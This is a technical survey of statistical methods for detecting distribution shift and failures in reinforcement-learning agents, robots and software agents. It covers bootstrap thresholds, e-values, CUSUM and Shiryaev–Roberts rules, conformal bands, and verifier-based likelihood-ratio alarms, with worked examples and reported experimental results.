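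2. Run the monitor on this stream exactly as in deployment, with every test time, every lookback window and every statistic.
3. Record the smallest p-value that occurs during the monitoring period.
4. Repeat this many times and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the simulated streams, such as 5%, has a p-value below it.

Each episode stays intact, so the simulated streams have the same correlation within episodes as the reference data. The monitor can also run several tests at once because the simulation accounts for all of them together. In the experiments, a short window caught large drops quickly, and a long one could detect small drops.

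The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality. It limits the chance of a false alarm only over a stated number of episodes, such as 5% per 50 episodes, so that chance grows with longer monitoring. It is also approximate, because the reference episodes are only a sample from the true distribution.

A p-value computed from B simulated values cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the simulated streams reach that minimum, the threshold equals the minimum and the monitor can never raise an alarm. The published algorithm checks for this and prompts the operator to increase B or accept more false alarms.

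### Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Greenberg and Mannor tested their methods on three standard simulated tasks. The agent keeps a pole pointing upwards in Pendulum, makes a two-dimensional cheetah run fast in HalfCheetah, and makes a human figure walk without falling in Humanoid.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
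| Episodes per test block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback windows, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

They trained an agent for each task, kept it fixed and then changed its environment. Some scenarios raised the *control cost*, the penalty for using force. Others changed gravity, mass or length, or added noise to the agent's actions. Each scenario had 100 blocks of episodes, each preceded by some normal episodes so that the change came partway through the stream.

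The comparison included three standard methods. One used the plain mean reward, and another was a CUSUM chart that divided each reward by the usual standard deviation at that step. The third, *Hotelling's test*, measures how far the list of step means has moved, in any direction, relative to its covariance. All three used bootstrap thresholds.

When there was no distribution shift, every test had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5% per block. This check is coarse because it used only 100 blocks, and 5 false alarms in 100 blocks are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

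In every block, the new tests detected the increased control costs in all three tasks and the added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The three standard methods had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect a change even when the control cost tripled. The variances of different steps in Pendulum can differ by a factor of 100,000, which would give the two-step example above a squared gain of about 25,000. Hotelling's test also uses the covariance matrix, but it divides its power among all possible changes, including improvements.

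Such unequal weights can also make the test fail. When the pole in Pendulum was longer than normal, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted sum did not detect the decline. The partial-degradation test also failed there because the weights were so extreme, though it worked when gravity was increased in HalfCheetah. Only a mixed test, which ran the plain mean alongside the partial-degradation test, worked in every scenario.

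When the pole was shorter than normal, by contrast, the mean reward over the whole episode rose, but the test raised an alarm because the heavily weighted rewards fell. Greenberg and Mannor see this as early detection of a change that could later do damage. That interpretation is reasonable for a shift monitor, but an operator who cares only about total reward would consider the alarm false.

The method needs a lot of reference data. Greenberg and Mannor averaged the HalfCheetah rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which reduced the covariance matrix from 500,500 separate entries to 820. When they tested smaller reference sets, 100 episodes were enough to find the most important weights, about 300 were enough to control false alarms reliably, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000.

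One likely reason is that they used the same episodes to estimate the weights and to set the threshold. The estimated weights overfit those episodes, so the weighted sum varies less in them than in new ones. For normally distributed rewards in 40 blocks per episode, a standard approximation gives a single 5% test a false-positive rate of about 16% with 100 reference episodes and 8% with 300. Using separate reference episodes for the weights and the threshold avoids this bias.

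### A Hotelling test that allows continual checking

Lindon's October 2026 paper describes a way to test several numbers per episode without simulating a threshold. The method applies to *clusters*, which are groups of dependent observations, such as all the measurements on one patient. An episode is therefore a cluster. The test updates its evidence only when a cluster is complete, and the observations within a cluster can depend on each other in any way.

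Suppose the operator summarises each episode by q numbers, such as its mean reward in each of q stages. There are n reference episodes and m new ones. Let d be the difference between the old and new means, and S the covariance matrix of the summaries, which the operator estimates from both groups. With M = nm/(n + m), Hotelling's statistic for two groups is T² = M dᵀS⁻¹d. Lindon's e-value is

E = a^(q/2) × [(1 + T²/ν) / (1 + aT²/ν)]^((ν + 1)/2),

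where ν = n + m − 2 and a = φ/(φ + M). The operator fixes φ before monitoring begins. A value of 1 suits shifts of about one standard deviation, and larger values suit smaller shifts.

Suppose a test has 100 reference episodes, one number per episode and φ = 1. If the new mean is exactly one standard deviation from the old one, E is 85 after 15 new episodes and 116 after 16, so it crosses a threshold of 100 at the 16th.

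This version is exact if the summaries are independent across episodes and normally distributed with the same covariance matrix before and after the shift. The distribution of T² without a shift then does not depend on the unknown means or covariances. E is the probability density of T² under a range of possible shifts, divided by its density under no shift, so its expected value is 1 without a shift. Lindon proves that E is also a test martingale, so the chance of it ever reaching 100 without a shift is at most 1%. The proof accounts for errors in the reference mean and covariance, so the test needs no confidence band like the one Shaer and colleagues use.

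A fixed number of reference episodes still limits what the test can detect, because M stays below n however many new episodes arrive. With 100 references and φ = 1, E never reaches 100 if the means differ by less than about 0.37 standard deviations. Lindon's proof that the test eventually detects every shift in the mean requires both groups to keep growing in proportion.

Using more numbers per episode (a larger q) can also weaken the test. E stays at 1 until there are more than q + 1 old and new episodes in total, and the factor a^(q/2) shrinks quickly as q grows. After 16 new episodes in the example, this factor is 0.26 for one number per episode and about one millionth for ten, unless the operator chooses a larger φ. A few well-chosen summaries are therefore better than all 1,000 rewards.

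Testing several numbers jointly can still be much faster than averaging separate bets on them. Lindon shows that, in the long run, an average of separate e-values grows as fast as the best one, and that the joint test grows at least as fast. Suppose an episode has two stages whose rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and a fault lowers only the first stage's mean, by one standard deviation. If the operator tests each new episode against known normal means, log evidence grows in the long run by 0.35 per episode for the best separate test and 0.66 for the joint test. The second stage helps even though the fault does not affect it, because its reward can be used to predict much of the random variation in the first stage's reward.

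### Clusters that are not normally distributed

Lindon's other version doesn't assume normality and allows clusters of different sizes. It uses *cluster-robust standard errors*, which estimate uncertainty from the variation between clusters instead of treating every observation as independent. If every cluster has the same layout, this version gives the same statistic as Hotelling's test on one summary per cluster. For a mean estimated from 100 runs of 30 images, the 3,000 images therefore provide 99 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs.

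The guarantee is *asymptotic*. If monitoring starts after m clusters and the operator sets φ in proportion to m, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chosen level in the limit of large m. The theorem does not give a sufficient value of m for a particular distribution, so an operator who starts after 20 episodes has no firm bound on the false alarm probability.

It also assumes that all clusters come from one distribution, which rules out a simple sequence of reference episodes followed by new ones. It does cover a comparison of new episodes with a fixed target, such as an agreed error rate, and an experiment that randomly assigns each episode to one of two cameras.

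Both versions also give a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. After 100 episodes, with φ = 10, the 95% interval for a single mean extends 3.1 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.98 for an ordinary interval, which is valid for only one look at the data. These intervals show how large a shift may be, so the operator can ignore one that is real but too small to matter.

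### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Assumptions about episodes | Reference data | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged bets | Exchangeable | One unused episode for each new one | Exact, for unlimited monitoring |
| Weighted sum with bootstrap | Independent, from one distribution | About 300 episodes in HalfCheetah | Approximate, for a stated number of episodes |
| Lindon, exact version | Independent, with normal summaries and equal covariances | More episodes for smaller shifts | Exact, for unlimited monitoring |
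| Lindon, cluster-robust version | Independent, from one distribution | None for a fixed target, but many clusters before monitoring starts | Asymptotic, for unlimited monitoring |

Averaged bets are the natural choice for images because they work with any classifier and need no covariance matrix. For rewards, the large differences in detection rates are a reason to weight the steps, preferably with the plain mean as a second test. Lindon's exact version suits summaries that are close to normal, such as averages over many steps, though averages of strongly correlated steps may not be.

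An operator can also use Greenberg and Mannor's weights in a test with an exact guarantee that does not require normality. The operator estimates the weights from one set of past episodes, computes the weighted sum of each remaining episode, and uses these sums as the scores in a conformal test martingale. Since a fixed formula turns each episode into one score, exchangeable episodes give exchangeable scores, and Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm probability. Ranking the scores discards some information about the size of a drop, so this test may take longer to detect a large one.

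## How quickly can a change be detected when its time is unknown?

A test martingale that has run for months without a shift is slow to detect one, because by then it has lost nearly all its wealth. Change-point rules let the bettor start again, but the operator usually has to accept that a false alarm will eventually happen. The rules below take one number per episode, such as the factor from a single guess or the average factor of a whole run.

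### The cost of a long quiet period

In the example game, the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.120 per episode before any change, so after 500 episodes it is typically near −60, a wealth of about 10⁻²⁶. If somebody then knocks the camera and the classifier guesses right every time afterward, each guess adds 0.380 to the logarithm. Reaching a wealth of 100 takes (60.1 + 4.6)/0.380, or 171 episodes, compared with 13 from a fresh start.

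Vovk treats this loss as unavoidable for a bettor who wants any chance of detecting a change, because betting against exchangeable data loses money. The delay can grow in proportion to the quiet period before the change, even when the bet suits the change perfectly. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, the betting curve matches the distribution after the change, but if the test has raised no alarm before the change, its delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of a long quiet period.

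### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Let L be the factor from the newest episode, 1.462 or 0.538 in the example game. A plain test martingale multiplies the old wealth by L. Two older rules change what L multiplies:

- **CUSUM**: new value = L × (the old value or 1, whichever is larger).
- **Shiryaev–Roberts**: new value = L × (the old value + 1), starting from 0.

CUSUM is the control chart described earlier, with multiplication in place of addition. Whenever the bettor has less than 1, they start again with 1. The result equals the largest growth to date of any bet started at a past episode. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the growth of all those bets instead of taking the largest. Vovk reports that it can be read as a portfolio that starts empty and invests a new dollar in the martingale at every step.

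Here are the three rules after one wrong guess, two right, one wrong and one right:

| | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wealth | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| CUSUM | 0.54 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 1.15 | 1.68 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.54 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 3.09 | 5.98 |

With a perfect classifier, the CUSUM statistic reaches 100 within 13 episodes of the shift, whether the quiet period lasted 5 episodes or 5,000. With an 80% accurate classifier, it takes about 26 episodes, while the plain test takes about 360 after 500 quiet episodes. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (Fremdt, 2013) finds the same kind of advantage for sums of measurements, where the restarting version is better when the change comes late.

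Restarts do not help much if the bet still loses money after the shift. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) explains that a CUSUM statistic should drift downwards before the change and upwards after it, and that the delay is very long if it still drifts downwards after the change. With the fixed stakes, a classifier that is right 60% of the time produces a slight downward drift, so CUSUM reaches its threshold only after a lucky run of correct classifications. By a rough calculation, this takes about 1,300 episodes for a threshold of 100,000, compared with about 570 for stakes suited to that accuracy.

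### A guarantee on the average run length

Restarting invalidates the bound from Ville's inequality. The bettor keeps receiving new money, so even without a shift a long enough lucky streak will eventually carry CUSUM over any threshold. What remains is a bound on the average run length, and Vovk's proof of it for Shiryaev–Roberts is short:

1. If there is no shift, L averages 1 given everything in the earlier episodes.
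2. The expected new value is therefore the old value plus 1, so the statistic minus the number of episodes is a fair game.
3. In a fair game, the expected value at the alarm equals the expected number of episodes until the alarm.
4. The value at the alarm is at least the threshold A, so the average run length is at least A.

The CUSUM statistic never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so with the same threshold CUSUM raises its alarm no earlier and has the same guarantee. If the operator restarts the rule after each alarm, the average gap between false alarms is also at least A.

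For Shiryaev–Roberts, this bound is close to the actual average run length. In the example game with A = 100, the last value before the alarm is below 100, so the value at the alarm is below 1.462 × 101 = 148. The average run length is therefore between 100 and 148 episodes. The bound is much looser for CUSUM, whose average run length at the same threshold is roughly 1,300 episodes, so the two rules are not comparable at equal thresholds.

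Correlation matters in step 1. Suppose constant light again makes all 30 guesses in a taxi run right or all of them wrong, with even odds in each run, and the monitor feeds them all into CUSUM. If all 30 are right, the statistic rises from 1 to about 89,000. If the next run's guesses are also right, it passes 100,000 on the first image of that run, but if they are wrong, it falls back to the start. It takes six runs on average to get two in a row with every guess right, so an operator who set the threshold at 100,000 would get a false alarm about every six runs.

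With one fair bet per episode, the run length and the delay are both measured in episodes. At the simulated evening's rate of one episode every 50 seconds, 100,000 episodes would take 58 days, or almost two years if episodes came every ten minutes.

### E-detectors and early false alarms

The general form of these rules is an *e-detector*, a nonnegative statistic that starts at 0. Whenever the operator chooses to stop, its expected value is at most the expected number of episodes so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM statistics are both e-detectors. Any average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can run several kinds of bet at once.

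An e-detector also limits false alarms over a fixed period. Stop at the alarm or after m episodes, whichever comes first. The expected value at that point is at most m. It is also at least A times the probability that the alarm has sounded. Hence

P(false alarm within m episodes) ≤ m/A.

For a limit of 1% over 1,000 episodes, the operator needs A = 100,000. With CUSUM, a perfect classifier takes 31 episodes to raise the alarm, and one with 80% accuracy takes about 64. The threshold is 1,000 times higher than before, but the delay is only about two and a half times as long because it grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

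An operator can shorten this delay by using simulation to set the threshold. This works because, with fresh references and no shift, the classifier's guesses behave exactly like independent fair coin tosses. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM threshold for an average run length of 100,000 is about 8,000, which a perfect classifier reaches in 24 episodes.

Better stakes would shorten the delay less than a better classifier would. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) restates a classical result for independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known. Among all rules with a given average run length, CUSUM with the ideal stakes has the smallest worst-case average delay. If the classifier's guesses are 80% accurate and the average run length is 100,000, that delay is about 60 episodes, compared with 64 for the fixed stakes.

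The average run length alone would be a poor guarantee against early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a rule that raises a false alarm at the first step with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh, so its average run length is 4. An e-detector with A = 4 would raise a false alarm at the first step with probability at most one quarter.

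Ramdas proves that the bound also holds when the monitoring period depends on the data. If an operator decides as they go when to stop watching, the false-alarm probability is at most the expected length of the period divided by A. The converse also holds, in that any rule that satisfies this bound for every such period is an e-detector with a threshold. Anyone looking for a better rule with the same guarantee therefore needs to consider only e-detectors. The theorem does not assume independence, but using it still requires constructing a statistic that meets the definition. With correlated observations, that means one fair bet per episode.

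Some operators may prefer a rule outside this class. Ramdas gives an example with independent normal observations and an average run length of 100. The rule has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and becomes stricter afterwards. If the mean is already one standard deviation too high when monitoring begins, the rule detects the shift at the first observation with probability 39%, compared with at most 9% for an e-detector. For later shifts, its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a chart with a constant limit. The rule could be a good choice just after a repair, when a fault is most likely to be present from the start.

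### Restarts with a bound on ever raising a false alarm

The operator can restart bets and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as they add no new money. They divide the starting sum of 1 among infinitely many accounts and open one at each episode, keeping the money in unopened accounts in cash. The bets in each account are fair, so the total is a test martingale, and a threshold of 100 again keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%.

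Later accounts start with less money because all the accounts share the starting sum. With weights that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose, the account that opens at episode 501 starts with about 1/19,500. It has to grow by a factor of about 1.95 million to reach 100, which takes 39 episodes with a perfect classifier. If the change comes after 5,000 episodes, detection takes 46 episodes, compared with almost 1,600 for the plain test.

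The table compares these guarantees and gives the delay of a perfect classifier after 500 quiet episodes. The last row is for the bootstrap of whole episodes, with a 5% limit per 50 episodes, and treats successive periods as independent.

| Rule | False alarm within 1,000 episodes | False alarm ever | Average run length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test, threshold 100 | At most 1% | At most 1% | Infinite | 171 |
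| Divided accounts, threshold 100 | At most 1% | At most 1% | Infinite | At most 39 |
| CUSUM, threshold 100,000 | At most 1% | Certain | At least 100,000 | At most 31 |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | No useful limit | Certain | At least 1,000 | At most 19 |
| Bootstrap, 5% per 50 episodes | About 64% | Certain | About 975 | Depends on the statistic |

The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, since 1,000 episodes contain 20 periods of 50. Divided accounts look like the best default for a monitor that should rarely interrupt anyone, because at 100,000 they need only eight more episodes than CUSUM to detect a change, and their guarantee holds indefinitely. CUSUM suits an operator who can investigate an occasional false alarm and then restart.

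### Optimal detection with conformal p-values

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas apply the same idea to conformal test martingales. In their simulations, a normally distributed score rose by 1.2 standard deviations after a quiet period. They ran 50 streams for each length of quiet period and set the false-alarm limit at 5%. For the longest quiet periods, restarting with divided accounts cut the median delay by a factor of about 350. Mixing several betting curves without restarts helped much less.

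Restarting cannot correct a badly chosen betting curve. In another of their examples, the p-values cluster in the middle of the interval after the change but still average one half, so a bettor using a straight-line curve keeps losing, and even CUSUM is slow to detect the change.

The full method therefore learns its bet from the stream. It cuts the stream into short blocks and records which p-values were common in the previous block. It then reorders the p-values so that the recently common ones get the highest ranks, and bets that high ranks will be frequent. The reordering uses only earlier p-values, so the reordered values remain independent and uniform when nothing has shifted.

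Let D be the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old one, which is the fastest rate at which the logarithm of wealth could grow if the bettor knew both distributions. If the change comes after T observations, the delay is close to (ln T)/D for a test that bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and close to (ln A)/D for one with an average run length of A. For late changes, no rule with the corresponding guarantee can do better to first order. These results hold in the limit of long quiet periods or long run lengths, and the simulations used a simpler version with a fixed betting curve. It is still unknown how well the learned version works on a few hundred episodes.

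The false-alarm guarantees hold under exchangeability alone, but the delay results assume independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it. In an episodic setting, each observation has to be a whole episode or one score computed from it.

### Which changes can any rule detect?

Suppose the stream changes after 20 episodes and the operator knows neither the old distribution nor the new one. The data then look like a stream that never changed but began with 20 unusual episodes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm under every distribution, it cannot be certain to detect all such early changes, however long it runs. The growing pool of reference observations has the same problem, because data from after the change dilute the data from before it.

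*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when prompt detection is possible with independent observations. The operator specifies a set of normal distributions and a set of faulty ones. Detection is prompt if, for each faulty distribution, the delay grows no faster than the logarithm of A, while the average run length is at least A and the probability of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. A single rule can achieve this for every faulty distribution exactly when there is a finite or countably infinite list of yes-or-no questions, each about a fixed number of observations, such that for every faulty distribution, at least one question has a higher probability of "yes" than under any normal distribution.

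An observation can be of any kind, including a complete taxi run, provided the runs are independent. A single random image can't reveal the fault that lowers the share of matching neighbours from 90% to 50%, but a rule that uses whole runs can detect it. Checking whether fewer than 70% of neighbouring images in a run match separates the two cases almost perfectly. If the operator also counts runs with 50% matching as normal, no rule can detect the fault.

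The proof turns each question into a bet and divides the money among the bets. Ramdas also constructs a set of faults in which each fault has a rule that would detect it, but no single rule detects them all. That example is highly artificial, and in practice the operator's choice of what counts as normal is likely to matter more.

An operator without a description of normal episodes can still look for a change from one unknown distribution to another. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, run a restarted bet against every candidate distribution and raise an alarm only when the smallest of the statistics reaches A. An alarm therefore means that no single candidate fits the whole stream. The average run length is at least A, and the limit of m/A applies.

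If a score has known spread and its mean shifts by d standard deviations after a long period without change, the detection delay is about 2(ln A)/d². With A = 100,000, that is 23 episodes for a shift of one standard deviation and 92 for a shift of half a standard deviation. These results assume independent observations, so each score must again summarise one episode. An appendix covers Markov chains.

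### Gradual drift

Most of this theory assumes that the distribution changes once and then stays fixed. A lens that slowly gathers dust changes it a little in every episode. Suppose the classifier's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% over 400 episodes, by a tenth of a percentage point per episode. For the first 120 episodes accuracy is below 62%, so the fixed stakes still lose on average and CUSUM keeps restarting. After k further episodes, the logarithm of the statistic has grown by about 0.0005k². The statistic reaches the threshold of 100,000 at k = 152, about 272 episodes after the drift began. After an abrupt jump to 90%, detection would have taken about 41 episodes.

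These figures ignore chance streaks in the data, which tend to trigger the alarm earlier. The plain test is slower here too. With a threshold of 100 and 500 episodes before the drift, it would need about 520 episodes.

Slow drift also makes it important to keep reference episodes from before the drift began. If the operator kept replacing them so that they were always 100 episodes old, they would differ from current episodes by only 100 episodes' worth of dust. The classifier's accuracy would level off near 60%, where the fixed stakes lose money, even as the lens kept getting dirtier.

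Drift has no single moment from which to measure the delay, so it is more useful to measure from when the model begins to fail. In the runway simulation, the recency monitor raised its alarm, on average, more than an hour before that point.

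## Can an alarm be raised before an episode ends?

A monitor can raise an alarm partway through an episode if that episode looks abnormal. One abnormal episode is often a good enough reason to stop a robot, but it is weak evidence of a distribution shift. Suppose 5% of taxi runs trigger an alarm without a shift and 30% with one. A single alarm then multiplies the odds of a shift by only 6. Tests for a shift can also use data from an unfinished episode, as Greenberg and Mannor's weighted sum does, but most of their evidence comes from earlier episodes.

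### One band for the whole episode

Most monitors of single episodes use a *conformal band*, an upper limit on a score that can differ from step to step. The operator builds it from past episodes:

1. Give every step of every past episode a score that is high when something looks wrong.
2. Average the scores at each step over one group of episodes. This gives the mean profile.
3. In each episode of a second group, the calibration episodes, find the largest amount by which the score ever rises above the mean profile.
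4. Choose a high quantile of these maxima as the margin. For n calibration episodes and a false-alarm rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest maximum, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. In a new episode, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the mean profile plus the margin.

With 19 calibration runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the margin is the largest of the 19 maxima. Suppose the score is the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the largest maximum is 1.4 metres. If the average distance at image 12 is 0.6 metres, the limit there is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 metres. A new run that is 2.1 metres off at image 12 triggers the alarm with 18 images still to come.

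Without a shift, each of the 20 episodes (19 for calibration and the new one) is equally likely to have the largest maximum, so the new episode has it with probability 1/20. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 calibration episodes. With 18, the probability would be 1/19, or about 5.3%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes at least 99.

Correlation between the images is not a problem here, because step 3 reduces each episode to one number, its maximum, and the maxima are exchangeable if the episodes are, however the images within them are correlated. A separate limit for each image would not work, because the operator would have to know how strong the correlation was. If 5% of normal runs exceeded the limit at each image, the share of normal runs with at least one alarm would be 5% under perfect correlation but 79% under independence. The maxima of the calibration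 runs already reflect the right amount of correlation.

The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so false alarms accumulate across episodes. At a false alarm rate of 5% per run, the simulated evening of 361 taxi runs would produce about 18 false alarms on average.

### Calibration on successful runs only

Designers usually build robot monitors to predict failure, so they calibrate the monitors only on successful runs. The guarantee is then that at most 5% of successful runs from the old distribution trigger an alarm. It doesn't limit alarms in failed runs, because the operator wants those alarms.

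The overall alarm rate can be high even without a shift. If 80% of normal runs succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 5% of the successful runs and 90% of the failed ones, it raises an alarm in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% of all runs. An operator who expected 5% would mistake this for a shift.

An operator looking for shifts should calibrate the band on all reference episodes, including the failed ones, but the resulting band detects failures poorly. If 20% of reference episodes fail and those episodes have the largest maxima, a band that flags 5% of reference episodes misses about three quarters of the failures.

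### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor called FAIL-Detect for robots that learn by imitating humans. Their best score comes from a neural network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to come out as unusually large noise, and the score is the squared size of that noise. They scale the margin in most of their tests so that the band is narrow at steps where normal runs agree and wide where they differ. (Their printed formula subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure dips. The band needs the opposite sign.)

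They tested it on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, with 1,000 normal runs per task and 2,000 in which the camera moved up by 10 centimetres partway through. They also had a two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever score did best on each task, so an operator who must pick one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

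A time-varying band also sped up detection with an older score, which measures how much the robot's successive plans disagree. In the nut task under normal conditions, replacing the score's constant threshold with a band cut the mean detection time from 352 steps to 119. A successful run takes about 151 steps, so alarms from the constant threshold came too late to be useful.

On the real robot, Xu and colleagues also changed the starting conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With a band calibrated under normal conditions, most of the scores they tried did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. They count the flagged successes as false alarms and suggest recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions. But a shift monitor should raise more alarms after such a change, and recalibrating would remove that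 increase.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor designed to distinguish failures from conditions that are merely unfamiliar. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are too high at the same time. One measures how unfamiliar recent observations are, and the other measures how uncertain the robot's choice of action is. Requiring both preserves the guarantee on false alarms, because the combined alarm can't occur more often than either score's own alarm.

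They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The results depend heavily on how they set the limits:

| Limit on the scores | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Mean time of alarm, as a share of the longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band for the whole episode | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant limit for the whole episode | 59% | 13% | 45% |
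| Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The paper's headline results, a balanced accuracy of 78% and alarms 30% of the way through an episode, come from the last row, which the guarantee does not cover. The band has the same balanced accuracy and fewer than half as many false alarms, but it raises alarms later.

Even the band's 16% is well above the intended rates, which ranged from 1% to 10%. One reason is that many of the successful test runs took place under changed conditions, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Another may be that Römer and colleagues used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to calibrate it. Scores are usually lower on a network's training data than on new data, which makes the band too low. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate runs.

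They also found that adding up a score from the start of an episode can make a detector look better than it is. Failed episodes tend to last longer, so their totals end up higher, but by then it is too late to predict the failure.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) note that successive measurements from a robot are correlated and therefore not exchangeable, so they use one statistic per run. Their detector includes a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. The score is the model's uncertainty about its prediction, smoothed over 50 steps, and the statistic is the highest score in the run.

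The main test used recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre while a technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away. The most common failure was a dropped cable. Each of 32 trials split the normal runs at random, using 7 to set the threshold and the other 7, along with 9 failures, to test it. With a target of at most 15% false alarms, the detector correctly classified 95% of the failures and 88% of the normal runs.

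The false-alarm rate of 12% is close to 1/8, the expected rate when the threshold is the largest of seven maxima. But the share of normal runs classified correctly had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between splits, so an operator with only one set of seven runs would know little about the true false-alarm rate. Ward and colleagues add that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave can make even whole runs non-exchangeable.

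Small calibration sets are common because real runs are expensive. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms, but in five of their eight real-robot settings they used only 12 to 18 runs to calculate the margin. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate a band can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%.

Later work casts doubt on unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the band and its calibration on successful runs but trained their score on failed runs as well. They tested it on robots that follow written instructions, including on tasks absent from the detector's training. On these new tasks in one simulation, their score reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with 55% for the noise-based score from FAIL-Detect and 60% for the action score from FIPER. On two sets of new tasks with a real robot arm, it reached 91% and 97%, compared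 with 66% and 84% for the noise-based score. These figures allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which would be far too many for most operators.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that unfamiliar observations alone do not reliably signal failure in broadly trained robots. They measure how much the actions chosen by several versions of the same model differ, and report an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. As robots get better at handling unfamiliar conditions, failure detectors and shift monitors will need increasingly different scores.

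### A likelihood ratio for an agent's task

Developers often have a second model, a *verifier*, score a software agent's work after each step of a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into an alarm for tasks that are going to fail.

Let p₁ be the probability density of the scores in tasks that succeed, and p₀ their density in tasks that fail. After t steps, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio

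M = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ).

Each new score multiplies M by the ratio of its two densities given all the earlier scores. In a task that will succeed, this factor averages 1 whatever the earlier scores were, because taking the average weights the ratio by p₁, which cancels the denominator and leaves p₀, a density that integrates to 1. M is therefore a test martingale within the task no matter how strongly the steps depend on one another, a property that the 30 guesses from one taxi run lacked.

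If the test raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, then by Ville's inequality the probability of an alarm during a successful task is at most α, however many steps the task takes.

Nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate M from past tasks with known outcomes. For each number of steps, they train a logistic regression to predict the chance of success from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule,

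M = (odds of failure given the scores) × (odds of success before any scores).

If 60% of tasks succeed and the predicted chance of success falls to 5%, M is 19 × 1.5 = 28.5. This is above 20, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. If the predicted chance falls only to 10%, M is 13.5, which is too low to raise an alarm.

Because an estimated ratio is only approximately fair, Sadhuka and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from a separate set of successful tasks. They record the largest M in each task and use a high value from this list as the threshold, much as a band uses the largest deviation in each episode.

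They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, three sets of questions and a collection of online chess games. The agents included the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and two agents that call external tools. The chess program Stockfish served as the verifier for the games. They calibrated on 20% of each dataset and tested on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

With the recommended threshold, false alarms stayed within the chosen limit on every dataset. The figures they give for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, use a very lenient limit of 50%:

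| Alarm rule | Successful tasks with a false alarm | Failing tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set from successful tasks | 48% | 81% |
| Threshold of 1/α | 21% | 62% |
| Verifier's own probability, recalibrated | 61% | 84% |

The threshold of 1/α is conservative because it allows for tasks of any length, and these tasks averaged fewer than five steps. In the chess games, which are much longer, the false alarm rate with this threshold exceeded the limit at strict settings because of errors in the estimated ratio. Calibration on 50 tasks also sometimes failed, but a few hundred were enough.

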